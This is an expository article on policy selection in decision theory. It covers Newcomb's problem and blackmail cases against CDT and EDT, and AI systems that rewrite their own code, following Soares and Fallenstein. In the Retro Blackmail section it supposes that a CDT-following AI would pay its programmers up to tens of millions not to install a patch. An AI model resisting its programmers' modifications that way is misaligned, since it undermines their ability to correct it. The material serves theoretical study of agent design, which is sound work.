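# Policy selection in decision theory: choosing a policy in advance as an answer to blackmail and self-modification problems

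## Actions, policies and predictors

Policy selection is a proposal in decision theory, the study of how an agent, whether a person or a computer program, should choose when it is unsure of the consequences of its choices. An agent that uses policy selection chooses a complete plan, with an action for everything it might observe, based on the beliefs it had before making any of those observations. It then follows the plan. This usually leads to the same behaviour as looking at the facts and doing what seems best. The behaviour can differ when someone else acts on a prediction of what the agent will do, as blackmailers often do.

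Suppose a blackmailer has a shop owner's private letters. Publishing them would cost the owner $3,000 in lost business and put the blackmailer at some risk of arrest, so he writes only to people he expects to pay. He demands $1,000 from the owner, who is certain that he will publish if she refuses. Paying would cost her $1,000 and refusing would cost her $3,000, so she pays. But he wrote to her only because he expected her to reason this way. If he had expected her to refuse, he would not have written, and she would have lost nothing.

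If a blackmail victim decides after the demand arrives, she finds that paying leaves her $2,000 better off than refusing. If she had decided a week earlier how to treat any demand that might come, she would have chosen to refuse. Policy selection is the view that she should still refuse after the demand arrives, because that is what she would have chosen beforehand.

### Expected utility and conditioning

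Decision theorists represent how much an agent values an outcome by a number, the outcome's utility. In most of the examples a dollar simply counts as one unit. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

EU(a) = Σ P(o if a) × U(o), summed over the possible outcomes o

The probabilities have to depend on the action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates this with a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he should not study. He overlooks that studying changes his chance of passing. Suppose passing adds 100 to his utility, the effort of studying subtracts 10, and studying raises his chance of passing from 40% to 80%. Then studying has an expected utility of 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70, and not studying has 0.4 × 100 = 40.

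One way to read the troublesome "if" in the formula is as conditioning. Conditioning on evidence means discarding every possibility the evidence rules out and rescaling the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to one. In symbols, P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided P(B) is not zero. Suppose 20 of the 100 shop owners in a town receive a demand, and 18 of those 20 would pay. Someone who learns only that a certain owner has received a demand should think it 90% likely that she would pay.

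The demand is evidence that she is a payer, but it did not make her one. One thing can be evidence about another even when neither influences the other. The encyclopedia's example is a coin of unknown bias. If one toss lands heads, heads is more probable on the next, though the first toss does not affect the second. There is an old dispute about whether an agent should count this kind of connection when it weighs its own actions, and predictors make the dispute more pressing.

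### From actions to policies

An observation is what the agent learns before it acts. A policy assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. The shop owner may or may not find a demand in the post, and in either case she can send $1,000 or keep it. With two possible observations and two actions, she has four possible policies.

| Policy | If a demand arrives | If no demand arrives |
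|---|---|---|
| Always send | Send $1,000 | Send $1,000 |
| Pay when threatened | Send $1,000 | Keep the money |
| Pay only when not threatened | Keep the money | Send $1,000 |
| Never send | Keep the money | Keep the money |

The count of policies includes ones that nobody would seriously consider, such as sending money to a blackmailer who has not asked for it. The count grows quickly. With three actions and ten possible observations, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, policies.

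A policy contains entries for situations that may never arise. If the owner's policy is never to send anything, and the blackmailer knows it, no demand comes and she never acts on the entry in the middle column. That entry still determines whether she receives a demand, because the blackmailer tries to guess it. An agent that updates before it decides will first condition on its observation and then compare the actions open to it. Once the demand has arrived, such an agent looks only at the middle column and asks which entry would leave it better off from then on.

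An agent with a policy can still respond to what it sees. "Take an umbrella if it is raining, otherwise leave it at home" is a policy. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) point out in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that conditioning on the observation is usually the best policy anyway. They add that any advantage lies with the agent that chooses among policies, because it can always choose to act as if it had conditioned, whereas an agent that conditions cannot always act as the best policy requires.

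### Two theories and Newcomb's problem

Evidential decision theory (EDT) reads the "if" as conditioning, so that the agent treats its own action as one more piece of evidence about the world. Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only what the action would bring about. Write x for what the agent has observed and E for the expected value of the utility U. Then the two rules are:

EDT: choose the action a with the highest E[U | Act = a, Obs = x]

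CDT: choose the action a with the highest E[U | do(Act = a), Obs = x]

The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It means setting the action as if from outside, so that only its effects change. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) reduces the theories to slogans: an evidential theorist chooses the action with the best news value, and a causal theorist chooses the action with the best causal effect.

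The two rules agree about the student with an exam, since studying is evidence that he will pass precisely because it helps him pass. They disagree about Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and has left it empty if she expected the agent to take both. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), the predictor has been right 99% of the time.

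| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

An agent who follows EDT calculates the expected value of each choice conditional on making it. If she takes one box, the predictor has probably foreseen it, and her expected value is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If she takes both, the million is there only if the predictor was wrong, and her expected value is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so she takes one box.

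An agent who follows CDT notes that the predictor has already filled the box or left it empty. If p is the probability that it is full, taking one box is worth p × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. The second is $1,000 higher for every value of p, so he takes both boxes and usually gets $1,000.

Causal theorists know that people who take one box end up richer. Their standard reply is that the predictor rewards irrationality, and that a choice can be irrational even when somebody pays handsomely for it. EDT, for its part, has awkward cases of its own. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion makes people fond of smoking and also gives nearly all of them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. An agent who follows EDT in its plain form gives up a pleasure that does her no damage, because smoking would be bad news about her arteries. (Some refinements of EDT avoid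 this, but they take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.)

Yudkowsky and Soares attribute the difference between the two cases to the predictor, who models the agent and reasons about what she will do, as a lesion does not. They support this with a thought experiment in which a follower of CDT can bind himself in advance. He would gladly commit to taking one box if the predictor had not yet made her prediction, but he would see no point in committing never to smoke. So even by CDT's own standards, predictors can make it worthwhile to settle one's behaviour early.

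Following EDT would not help the shop owner, because both formulas contain the term Obs = x. Once she has received the demand, paying costs her $1,000 and refusing costs her $3,000, whichever rule she uses. Newcomb's original problem does not show this, because the agent sees nothing that bears on the prediction before she chooses, so choosing an action is the same as choosing a policy. In a variant by Gary Drescher, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts the million in the second box only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. Followers of EDT and CDT would both take the two full boxes. A competent predictor foresees that, so they almost always find the second box empty.

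### Predictors that make mistakes

A predictor, in this literature, is anyone who acts on a forecast of what the agent would do in a given situation. Very little depends on the predictor being perfect, though the thought experiments often make it so and seem unrealistic as a result. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right with probability q, whichever choice the agent makes, then under EDT one box is worth q × $1,000,000 and both boxes are worth $1,001,000 − q × $1,000,000. One box is therefore worth more whenever q exceeds 50.05%.

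The blackmailer needs to be a better judge than that, but not by much. Suppose he reads people correctly nine times out of ten. An owner whose policy is to pay receives a demand with probability 0.9 and loses $900 on average. An owner whose policy is to refuse receives one with probability 0.1, when he has misjudged her, and loses $300 on average. Followers of CDT can accept this calculation too if the owner fixes her policy before the blackmailer assesses her, because her policy is then among the causes of what he expects.

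Making the predictor infallible does not settle the dispute between the two theories either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry argues on behalf of CDT that whoever takes one box would still have done better by taking both, so the choice is not simply between a million and a thousand. Arif Ahmed's "Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem" (2015) treats the feeling that infallibility matters as a cognitive illusion, according to its abstract on PhilPapers. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If one shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048, the other very probably does too, and an occasional fault in the circuitry only weakens that inference.

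People can predict each other, but programs can be predicted much more accurately, which is one reason so many of the examples use them. MacDermott and colleagues observe that humans rarely meet exact copies of themselves or oracles who foresee their behaviour, whereas other agents can copy or inspect an AI system's source code or its weights (the learned numbers that determine what it does). Someone who has the code can run it on the input "a demand has arrived" and see whether it pays, without sending a demand. Soares and Fallenstein assume, for simplicity, that their blackmailer can predict perfectly from the source code. They also describe a system whose programmers know its inner workings and can predict it with 90% accuracy, which they argue is enough to put it in a problem like Newcomb's.

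### Where the idea comes from

*Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier, 1994) took an early step with an example of two neighbouring farmers. One farmer's crops ripen a week before the other's, and each would do better if they brought in both harvests together. The first farmer is about to sell up and retire to Florida, so once his neighbour has helped him, he gains nothing by helping in return. The neighbour is a good judge of sincerity and expects this, so both harvest alone. The philosopher David Gauthier argues that the first farmer has the wrong idea of what counts as a reason. He should rate ways of deliberating by how well his life goes if he uses them, counting the opportunities they open as well as the actions they lead to. A farmer who deliberates this way can sincerely promise to help, and he keeps the promise even though by then he would do better not to. Gauthier adds a condition that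 the farmer should keep an assurance only if keeping it leaves him better off than never having given it. Policy selection, which evaluates policies by the prior (the probabilities held before the observations), has no such condition.

In 2009 the computer engineer Wei Dai reached a similar view by asking what output a program should return for a given input if it has access to its own source code. Dai's theory is called updateless decision theory (UDT) because the program evaluates its options without conditioning on its observations. In the first version the program chose an output only for the input it had received, but Dai later revised the theory so that it chooses a whole mapping from inputs to outputs. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister 2011) describes the revised procedure, in which the program works out the best mapping before any input arrives and then just looks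 up the answer. UDT also contains a separate idea about logical dependence, the relation between two computations whose outputs must vary together though neither causes the other.

Christopher Meacham reached much the same rule in a dispute about binding, or fixing one's later choices in advance. Some philosophers had argued that if an agent does badly only because it cannot bind itself, its decision theory is not to blame. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) replies that this amounts to saying the agent would do fine in some other situation. He proposes a rule that avoids the problem without binding, on which the agent should do what it would have bound itself to do, judged by its initial beliefs. The agent need not have planned for the situation or even thought about it beforehand. Meacham calls this cohesive decision theory and allows for causal and evidential versions, though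 most of his discussion of it is in one long footnote.

Soares and Fallenstein use the name "policy selection" in their 2014 report, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make advanced AI safe. They credit Gauthier and Dai with the idea and mention a similar procedure by Meacham. Their case for it centres on an example of blackmail, in which a researcher who has obtained the source code of a stock-trading AI system blackmails the system.

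## How blackmail exploits an agent that decides after seeing the threat

The researcher in Soares and Fallenstein's example has written a computer virus that would crash the stock market. The crash would cost him at least $150 million, and it would cost the AI system, which has grown rich by trading, at least as much. Once he deploys the virus it lies dormant for a day, and only a payment of $100 million from the system can stop it. Soares and Fallenstein call this Counterfactual Blackmail. It goes as follows:

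1. The researcher reads the system's source code and works out whether it would pay if it learned that the virus was in place.
2. Unless he is quite sure that it would pay, he does nothing, because an unpaid demand would hurt him too. If he is sure, he deploys the virus.
3. He sends the system proof of what he has done and asks for the money.
4. The system compares its options. Paying costs $100 million and refusing costs at least $150 million, so it pays.

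A system that follows CDT may well wish that the researcher had never deployed the virus, but nothing it does now can change that. EDT leads to the same choice, as it did for the shop owner, because the system conditions on the message whether it is considering paying or refusing. (If the researcher never made mistakes, refusing after the message would have probability zero and the system could not condition on it. Allowing him a very rare mistake avoids this.)

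If the system had been one that refuses, the researcher would have seen that in its code and not made the threat. He cares because the threat gains him $100 million if the system pays and loses him $150 million if it refuses. If he is indifferent to risk, the threat is worth making when he thinks the system is more than 60% likely to pay. Soares and Fallenstein make him very averse to risk, so he wants to be surer than that. A system that only compares paying with refusing will pay any amount smaller than the harm threatened, even $149 million.

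Yudkowsky and Soares later gave the story smaller sums and called it Mechanical Blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and her victim, and a program that would publish it at a cost of $1,000,000 to each of them. Once the program is running, only a $1,000 transfer from the victim within 24 hours can stop it. She starts the program, which automatically notifies the victim, only if she predicts that the victim will pay. Since she would risk $1,000,000 to gain $1,000, she would need to be more than 99.9% sure. The victim's decision is easier than in the first story, since paying costs a thousandth of what refusing costs, and followers of CDT and EDT both pay.

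In both stories the harm follows automatically unless the victim pays. An ordinary blackmailer might back down because carrying out the threat would hurt him too, but in these stories the blackmailer has no decision left to make.

### Paying for good news

Soares and Fallenstein's other scheme, Evidential Blackmail, contains no threat. There are rumours of a scandal that would force out the chief executive of a company in which the system has invested. The system thinks there is a 0.4% chance that the scandal is real, in which case the system will lose $150 million. The researcher, who has a reputation for honesty, finds out the truth. He also predicts whether the system would pay him $100 million on receiving a certain message, and he uses both to decide whether to send it.

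| | He predicts that the system would pay | He predicts that the system would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| No scandal | He sends the message | He sends nothing |
| Scandal | He sends nothing | He sends the message |

The message explains this procedure and asks for the $100 million. It does not reveal whether there is a scandal.

A system that follows EDT reasons that, given the message, it loses $100 million if it pays, because there is no scandal, and $150 million if it refuses, because there is one. So it pays. But paying does nothing to prevent a scandal, and a system that follows CDT takes this into account. If p is the probability of a scandal, paying costs $100 million + p × $150 million and refusing costs p × $150 million. Refusing is $100 million cheaper whatever p is, so the CDT system refuses.

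The researcher can make a lot of money from a follower of EDT. A system that would pay gets the message whenever there is no scandal, 99.6% of the time, while one that would refuse gets it only in the other 0.4% and keeps its money. The philosopher David Lewis had complained long before that EDT amounts to "an irrational policy of managing the news", and Soares and Fallenstein offer their case as an example of this.

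In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, XOR Blackmail, a woman has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000, and the predictor asks her for $1,000. (XOR, or "exclusive or", is true when exactly one of two statements is true.) Yudkowsky, in the wiki entry *termite dilemma*, objects to the name because this is not what people normally mean by blackmail and the predictor did not put the termites there. He also describes how the predictor could make a business of finding followers of EDT whose buildings have no termites and writing to all of them. Owners who would refuse to pay get a letter only if they do have termites, so for them it is a free and useful warning.

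How accurate the predictor must be for the blackmail to work depends on how likely the disaster was beforehand and how much the blackmailer demands. Suppose the owner thought the rumour as likely to be true as false, and the predictor is right with probability q whatever she does. Once she has the letter, the probability of termites is 1 − q conditional on paying and q conditional on refusing. If q is only 51%, her expected loss is $491,000 conditional on paying and $510,000 conditional on refusing, so as a follower of EDT she still pays. The break-even point is 50.05%, as in Newcomb's problem. The stock-trading case requires a much more accurate predictor, because the scandal was very unlikely to begin with and the researcher wants two thirds of what it would cost. If he were right 99% of the time, a scandal would be only about 28% likely conditional on refusing, so a follower of EDT would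 refuse. It pays only if he is right more than about 99.8% of the time.

Soares argues that the owner should refuse to pay even after she gets the letter. In *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent*, an exchange published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2017, an anonymous commenter tells him that never paying is the best strategy at the start, but that paying is best once the letter has arrived. Soares disagrees with the second half and says that whoever pays is "basically just burning $1000". If the predictor is accurate, an owner who would pay gets the letter exactly when she has no termites, and an owner who would refuse gets it exactly when she has them. Both are equally likely to have termites, so being willing to pay only changes which houses get the letter.

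EDT's standard answer to the smoking lesion problem is the tickle defence, developed by the philosopher Ellery Eells. A craving for cigarettes is already evidence of the lesion, so someone who notices her craving learns nothing more about her arteries by smoking. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this does not help with the termites. However well the owner knows her own desires, the letter links the termites to her payment, not to a desire to pay. She pays even if she already knows that she will. MIRI's *New paper* (2017), which announced an article by Soares and the philosopher Ben Levinstein, presents this as the advantage of XOR Blackmail over earlier cases against EDT. The tickle defence would work if the owner's self-knowledge gave her all the evidence about the prediction that her action could. Refusing would then suggest that the predictor had made a mistake, not that she had termites.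 The defence fails here because the predictor forecasts the action itself, and does so more accurately than she could from her feelings.

### What defenders of EDT can reply

An evidentialist can argue that the owner should consider only the situations she might actually be in. To judge how well off she would be if she paid, she should look at the possibilities in which she pays, and given the letter, those have no termites. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, are critics of EDT, but they present the case for it in much this way and concede that, so stated, it is far from clearly irrational. Ahmed (2021), in *Evidential Decision Theory*, defends the general view that people should consider what their decisions reveal instead of what those decisions cause.

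Lewis also compared followers of EDT to ostriches. As Isaacs and Levinstein report, Ahmed answers that a truly ostrich-like theory would recommend tampering with one's own beliefs, for instance by taking a pill that makes everything seem wonderful, and EDT does not recommend this. The owner who pays is not fooling herself either, since she correctly believes that her house has no termites.

An evidentialist who pays can even point to results. In a debate in Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*, an evidentialist called Erica says that long-run riches are evidence of rationality, so long as the people being compared face the same choice repeatedly. Among people who receive the predictor's letter, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000. A critic can object that refusers do better once we also count the people who received no letter, because refusers have termites just as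 often as payers and never send any money. Erica can at least reply that she is being consistent, since in Newcomb's problem she also compares people who have the same evidence.

The closest published exchange is about an older case by the philosopher Frank Arntzenius, which Schwarz's *Why ain'cha rich?* describes. The Yankees beat the Red Sox 90% of the time. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before you bet, a perfect predictor tells you whether your bet will win. Whichever answer you get, the Red Sox bet has the better payoff, so followers of EDT always bet on the Red Sox. They lose 70 cents a game on average, while followers of CDT bet on the Yankees and gain 70 cents. As with the termites, the message connects the agent's action to a fact that the action cannot influence.

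Ahmed and Price (2012), in *Arntzenius on 'Why ain'cha rich?'*, reply that the example is subtly incoherent and so does not damage EDT. Isaacs and Levinstein mention two oddities that Ahmed and Price discuss at length: somebody predicts whether bets will win, and the argument is only about the long run. These complaints seem weaker against XOR Blackmail. Its predictor inspects a house and forecasts a person's behaviour, neither of which is strange in itself, and an owner without termites who pays loses $1,000 after just one letter.

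An evidentialist could still object to relying on such an accurate predictor. Isaacs and Levinstein think XOR Blackmail counts against EDT, but they prefer their own case, which has no such predictor. John's captors toss a coin in private and will torture him if it lands tails. They then show him a light in each of two rounds. The light is red 90% of the time if the coin landed tails and 10% of the time if it landed heads. When he sees red, he can pay $1 to ensure that any later light is also red, after which they erase his memory. Paying has no effect on the coin. But if John is someone who pays, the red light he sees may result from his own earlier payment, so it is weaker evidence of tails. In one version, torture is 90% likely conditional on not paying and about 87% likely conditional on paying, so a follower of EDT pays, even though paying doesn't seem to benefit him.

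Weatherson (2024), in *Why ain't evidentialists rich?*, gives another case in which followers of EDT predictably do worse than followers of CDT, but he also warns that for almost any pair of theories, there are cases in which one does better on average than the other. This warning applies to both the virus and termite cases. Anyone who uses these cases against CDT or EDT needs to explain what goes wrong in them, as well as who loses money.

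### How the prediction drops out of the victim's reasoning

In all four stories, as in the shop owner's, the chance of receiving the message depends on how the victim would respond to it. The table assumes a perfect or nearly perfect predictor.

| Case | Chance that a payer gets the message | Chance that a refuser gets it | Follower of CDT | Follower of EDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual Blackmail | 100% | 0% | Pays | Pays |
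| Mechanical Blackmail | 100% | 0% | Pays | Pays |
| Evidential Blackmail | 99.6% | 0.4% | Refuses | Pays |
| XOR Blackmail | Chance of no termites | Chance of termites | Refuses | Pays |

Once a victim has conditioned on the message, she assigns it a probability of 100% whichever action she considers. She therefore ignores the difference between the second and third columns when she decides, although the blackmailer's whole plan depends on it.

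CDT protects its followers from the termite letter because they see that paying does not get rid of termites. It still leaves them open to the virus threat, since paying does stop the virus. Being an agent that would refuse also helps more against the virus. A system that would refuse to pay suffers no harm because the researcher never deploys the virus, while an owner who would refuse to pay for the letter gets termites as often as anyone else and saves only the $1,000.

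Things are quite different if the blackmailer does not care what he predicts. Suppose the researcher cannot read source code and deploys his virus against every trading system he comes across. Payers and refusers are then equally likely to receive his demand. Refusing costs at least $50 million more than paying and does not keep anyone safe, so a system would do best to pay even if it settled the question before he appeared. Hence a threat gives no special reason for refusal just by being a threat. Refusing has to make the threat less likely. (A blackmailer who understands this may try to commit himself to making threats regardless.)

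### In defence of paying

Many philosophers accept that the victims of the virus and the program would pay, and think they would be right to. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz gives the example of Stormy, who has found out about Donald's indiscretion. If Donald refuses her demand and exposes her, they both suffer, so he is better off paying. Stormy knows this, so she blackmails him. Donald would have done better if he had been irrational and she had known it. Schwarz calls it standard lore in decision theory that there are situations where irrational people do better, and he does not think these situations show that paying is a mistake.

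In Schwarz's more extreme version of the case, a person can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once. He thinks it would be insane to refuse. Even if people who refuse are rarely blackmailed, this person already is, and "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table". Schwarz stipulates that the blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, so even a committed refuser could end up in this position. The victim is also certain never to be in a similar situation again, which removes the everyday argument that paying encourages the blackmailer or others to come back for more.

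On this view, the victim loses because they have met someone who preys on rational people. Causal decision theorists have long said something similar about Newcomb's problem, and Yudkowsky and Soares's reply to them also applies to blackmail. The blackmailer cares only whether her victims pay, not how they reason, so anyone could avoid her by predictably refusing to pay.

Gallow's causalist, Chloe, would object to the comparison behind this answer. She complains that Erica compares people who had different opportunities, and she judges rationality by the wealth people create over the long run, not the wealth they end up with. In the virus case, this standard favours the system that pays, because it had to choose between losing $100 million and losing $150 million and chose the smaller loss. A refusing system is richer because nobody gave it that choice, and it would lose the full $150 million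 if the researcher ever misread its code.

Schwarz adds that an agent can avoid blackmail without giving up CDT. If Donald were so proud that he would rather have both himself and Stormy suffer than submit, refusing would better satisfy his preferences, and Stormy would leave him alone. So the success of people who refuse is not in itself an argument for a new decision theory. But this solution changes what Donald wants, and it doesn't settle what he should do if he has no such pride and cares only about the damage.

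The disagreement is about whether it matters how the victim got into the situation. Schwarz says in the comments on his post that it generally does not. He thinks a better test of a decision theory is how well its followers do across a wide range of problems, however those problems came about, and that selfish followers of CDT generally do better on this test than selfish followers of Yudkowsky and Soares's theory. He admits that he cannot prove this is the right test, and that neither side can refute the other from neutral premises.

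The payer's position is uncomfortable because she would have agreed with her critics a little earlier. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that, before the blackmailer made her prediction, followers of both CDT and EDT would have paid for the chance to bind themselves to refuse. But a follower of CDT would see no point in binding herself if the blackmailer based the prediction on an old copy of her source code, as in a variant called Retro Blackmail.

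## Why self-modification repairs only part of the fault

Soares and Fallenstein argue that a program that starts with CDT and can edit its own code would get rid of much of its bad behaviour, but never all of it. They are answering the objection that perhaps nobody needs a new decision theory if followers of CDT would pay to bind themselves before a blackmailer assesses them. A person may find it hard to bind herself, but a program could rewrite itself to refuse blackmail as soon as it saw the danger coming. On this view, its programmers could start it off with CDT and leave it to correct the faults.

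Rewriting its own code works well for an agent whose blackmailer has not yet looked at that code. Suppose the stock-trading system thinks there is a 10% chance that the researcher will get hold of its code next month and consider using his virus. If he does and the system has not changed, he will see that it pays blackmailers, and it will lose $100 million. If it has rewritten itself to refuse, he will see that and leave it alone. Rewriting today would causally affect what he sees next month, so a CDT agent counts the benefit and will spend up to $10 million on the change.

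### Rules that do not recommend themselves

The philosopher Brian Skyrms pointed out in 1982 that choosing a decision rule is itself a decision problem, so we can apply a decision rule to it. Skyrms called a rule self-recommending if it then favours itself. Meacham defines this more exactly using complete strategies, which assign an act to every decision problem the agent might face. Given an agent's beliefs and values, a rule recommends itself if the strategies its followers would carry out are among those it rates highest.

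No sensible rule can pass this test for every agent. Suppose a woman knows that a coin landed heads, but also that she will have forgotten this by the time she can bet on it. By EDT's standard, always betting on heads may look better to her now than following EDT later, but the fault is in her memory rather than in EDT. Meacham therefore excludes from the test agents who expect to lose information, change their values or break the rule.

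CDT and EDT still fail for some of the remaining agents. An EDT agent about to face Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes expects to take both boxes and get $1,000. She also calculates that someone who would leave the $1,000 box behind, no matter what they saw in the other box, would almost certainly get $1,000,000.

Meacham's example for CDT involves no predictor. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces (a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on) and offers them to Eve one after another, faster and faster, finishing within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, but if she takes infinitely many she loses her place in Eden, a loss of 10. One more piece never makes the difference between a finite and an infinite number, so she accepts each one and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If she could bind herself at the start, she would commit to stopping after, say, the first hundred pieces.

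Binding solves both problems, because Eve can bind herself before the first offer and the follower of EDT can bind herself before she sees the boxes. Meacham notes that binding does not always help a follower of CDT. If the predictor in Newcomb's original problem made the prediction before the agent was born, nothing the agent does can affect it, so the agent sees no reason to bind herself to take one box.

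### Before and after the copy

Soares and Fallenstein show how the same agent can want to rewrite itself at one moment and decline at another. Their example uses the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without communicating. The table gives one player's payoff.

| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
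| Defect | 3 | 1 |

If p is the probability that the other player cooperates, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1. A CDT agent therefore defects, even against an exact copy of itself. The copy also defects, so each gets 1, though each would have got 2 if both had cooperated.

Now suppose that events happen in this order:

1. The agent has a chance to rewrite itself.
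2. Someone copies the agent.
3. Each of the two agents has a chance to rewrite itself.
4. The two agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma against each other.

At step 1, a follower of CDT sees that whatever it writes into its code will also end up in the copy. If it changes nothing, both agents will defect and it will get 1. If it rewrites itself to cooperate, both will cooperate and it will get 2, so it makes the change. (This assumes that the agents will not be able to tell which of them is the original. If they could, a selfish agent would do better with code that defects in the original and cooperates in the copy.)

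Suppose instead that the agent misses its chance at step 1. At step 3 it can make the same change, but now it declines. The other agent already exists, and editing one program doesn't change the other, so the agent again compares 2p with 2p + 1. The other agent makes the same comparison, and they both defect.

The agent wants the same thing at step 3 as it did at step 1 and has learned nothing surprising in between, but its choice at step 3 has fewer effects. Soares and Fallenstein say that an agent's preferences determine what it is aiming at only when combined with its method of working out what would happen if it acted differently. They call this combination its "optimization target". A CDT agent works out what would happen by counting effects from the present moment onwards, so its target changes over time. At step 1 it can foresee that by step 3 it will judge its options by a different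 standard, which leads to a worse result by its current standard. It therefore has a reason to lock in the current standard.

Declining the change at step 3 would be correct for an outsider. Soares and Fallenstein point out that a programmer who could edit one of the two agents after the copying, and who cared only about that agent's payoff, should make it defect. The programmer's decision is no evidence of what the other agent will do, but when the agent itself decides, the other agent is considering the same question with the same code.

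A follower of EDT would cooperate with its copy without any rewriting, because its own cooperation is evidence that the copy will cooperate. But Soares and Fallenstein say that EDT is unstable in a similar way, as their Evidential Blackmail case can illustrate. Before any message arrives, a system that would pay has an expected loss of $100.2 million, nearly all of it to the researcher. A system that would refuse has an expected loss of only $0.6 million, from the small chance of a scandal. A follower of EDT would therefore rewrite itself to refuse. Once the message has arrived, rewriting itself would be evidence of a scandal, so it leaves its code alone and pays. EDT's evaluation of a policy changes when the agent learns something, whereas CDT's changes when something passes out of the agent's causal reach.

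### What CDT turns itself into

Soares and Fallenstein also work out what a CDT agent would become if it could rewrite itself however it liked. At the time of rewriting, t, it would choose to act from then on in whatever way has the best causal consequences as judged from t. This one change covers every later problem, so the agent does not have to foresee each blackmailer separately. It will cooperate with copies made after t and refuse to pay blackmailers who read its code after t. But it will still act like a CDT agent towards anyone whose prediction rests on information from before t.

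People usually call this successor "son of CDT". According to *Son of CDT*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, the successor takes one box in Newcomb's problem if the predictor examined the successor itself, but both boxes if the predictor examined the original agent and worked out what successor it would write. A comment on *can you control the past* adds that it still takes both boxes in the second case even if the predictor could foresee exactly how the rewriting would turn out.

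Whether self-modification protects a system from a blackmailer depends on which version of its code he reads, not on when he makes his prediction. Suppose a system rewrites itself on Monday. One researcher reads the new code on Tuesday, finds that the system would refuse to pay, and gives up. Another makes his prediction on Friday, using a backup from the previous Sunday. He can still blackmail the system successfully, because nothing it did on Monday affected the backup.

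The successor will not close this gap later, because it judges everything from Monday's point of view, when Sunday's backup was already out of reach. According to Arbital, any further agents the successor builds will treat the same moment as special. A system could therefore keep getting better at pursuing its target without ever correcting the target.

Demski's *Understanding Trust* treats this kind of question as a safety issue, because designers want to know which properties of a system will persist once it can modify itself. Its results concern several versions of UDT, not CDT.

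### Retro Blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein's Retro Blackmail is designed to exploit the gap. The researcher, as cautious as before, again demands $100 million to stop a virus that would cost the system $150 million. This time he has a copy of the system's original source code. After he obtains it, but before he decides what to do, the system gets a chance to rewrite itself. The system knows all of this. The researcher takes the system's chance to rewrite itself into account, but he has to work out from the original code whether the system will use it.

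Suppose the system can install a patch that would make it refuse all such demands. Its loss depends on its own choice and on what the researcher concludes from the original code:

| | The original code would accept the patch | The original code would decline the patch |
|---|---|---|
| The system accepts the patch | No threat, no loss | Threat, loses $150 million |
| The system declines the patch | No threat, no loss | Threat, loses $100 million |

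A follower of CDT compares the two rows one column at a time. The researcher will act on what the original code would do, and installing the patch now does not change that code. If the original code would accept the patch, the researcher will stay away whatever the system does. If it would decline, he will deploy the virus, and then the system would rather pay than suffer the crash. The system declines the patch because declining is never worse and may be $50 million better. The researcher can predict this, so he deploys the virus and gets his money.

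Soares and Fallenstein want a decision theory that supports a different line of reasoning, which starts from the premise that the original code, faced with the same question, will reach the same conclusion as the system. The researcher will therefore have foreseen whether the system accepts the patch, and will threaten it only if it declines. With a perfect predictor, only the top left and bottom right cells can occur. The system is choosing between losing nothing and losing $100 million, so it should accept.

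A system that follows CDT would even pay its programmers not to install the patch. If it thinks that its original code would decline the patch with probability p, the patch has an expected cost of p × ($150 million − $100 million). With p at 50%, the system would pay up to $25 million to avoid it. Soares and Fallenstein note that p could consistently be 1, depending on how the system represents the situation, and that the system would then pay $49 million. It would still have to pay the researcher afterward, for a total of $149 million. A system whose code led it to accept the patch would have kept the $149 million.

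Soares and Fallenstein say that a system following CDT would decline the patch even if it could install it before the researcher had seen any code, so long as it expected him to read the original version. That version is in the system's past from the moment the system first runs, so the patch cannot affect it. Policy selection alone does not solve this problem. If the system chooses a whole policy but evaluates it by its causal effects, it still pays, because the policy has no causal effect on what the original code would do. A solution also needs an account of how the policy and the prediction depend on each other.

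EDT does better here, because accepting the patch is excellent evidence that the original code would accept it too. An EDT agent would therefore install the patch if it had the chance before the demand. But Meacham describes a case in which an EDT agent knows what is in both of Newcomb's boxes from the moment it begins to exist. It never had a chance to bind itself before learning their contents, so it takes both boxes.

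### What the argument assumes

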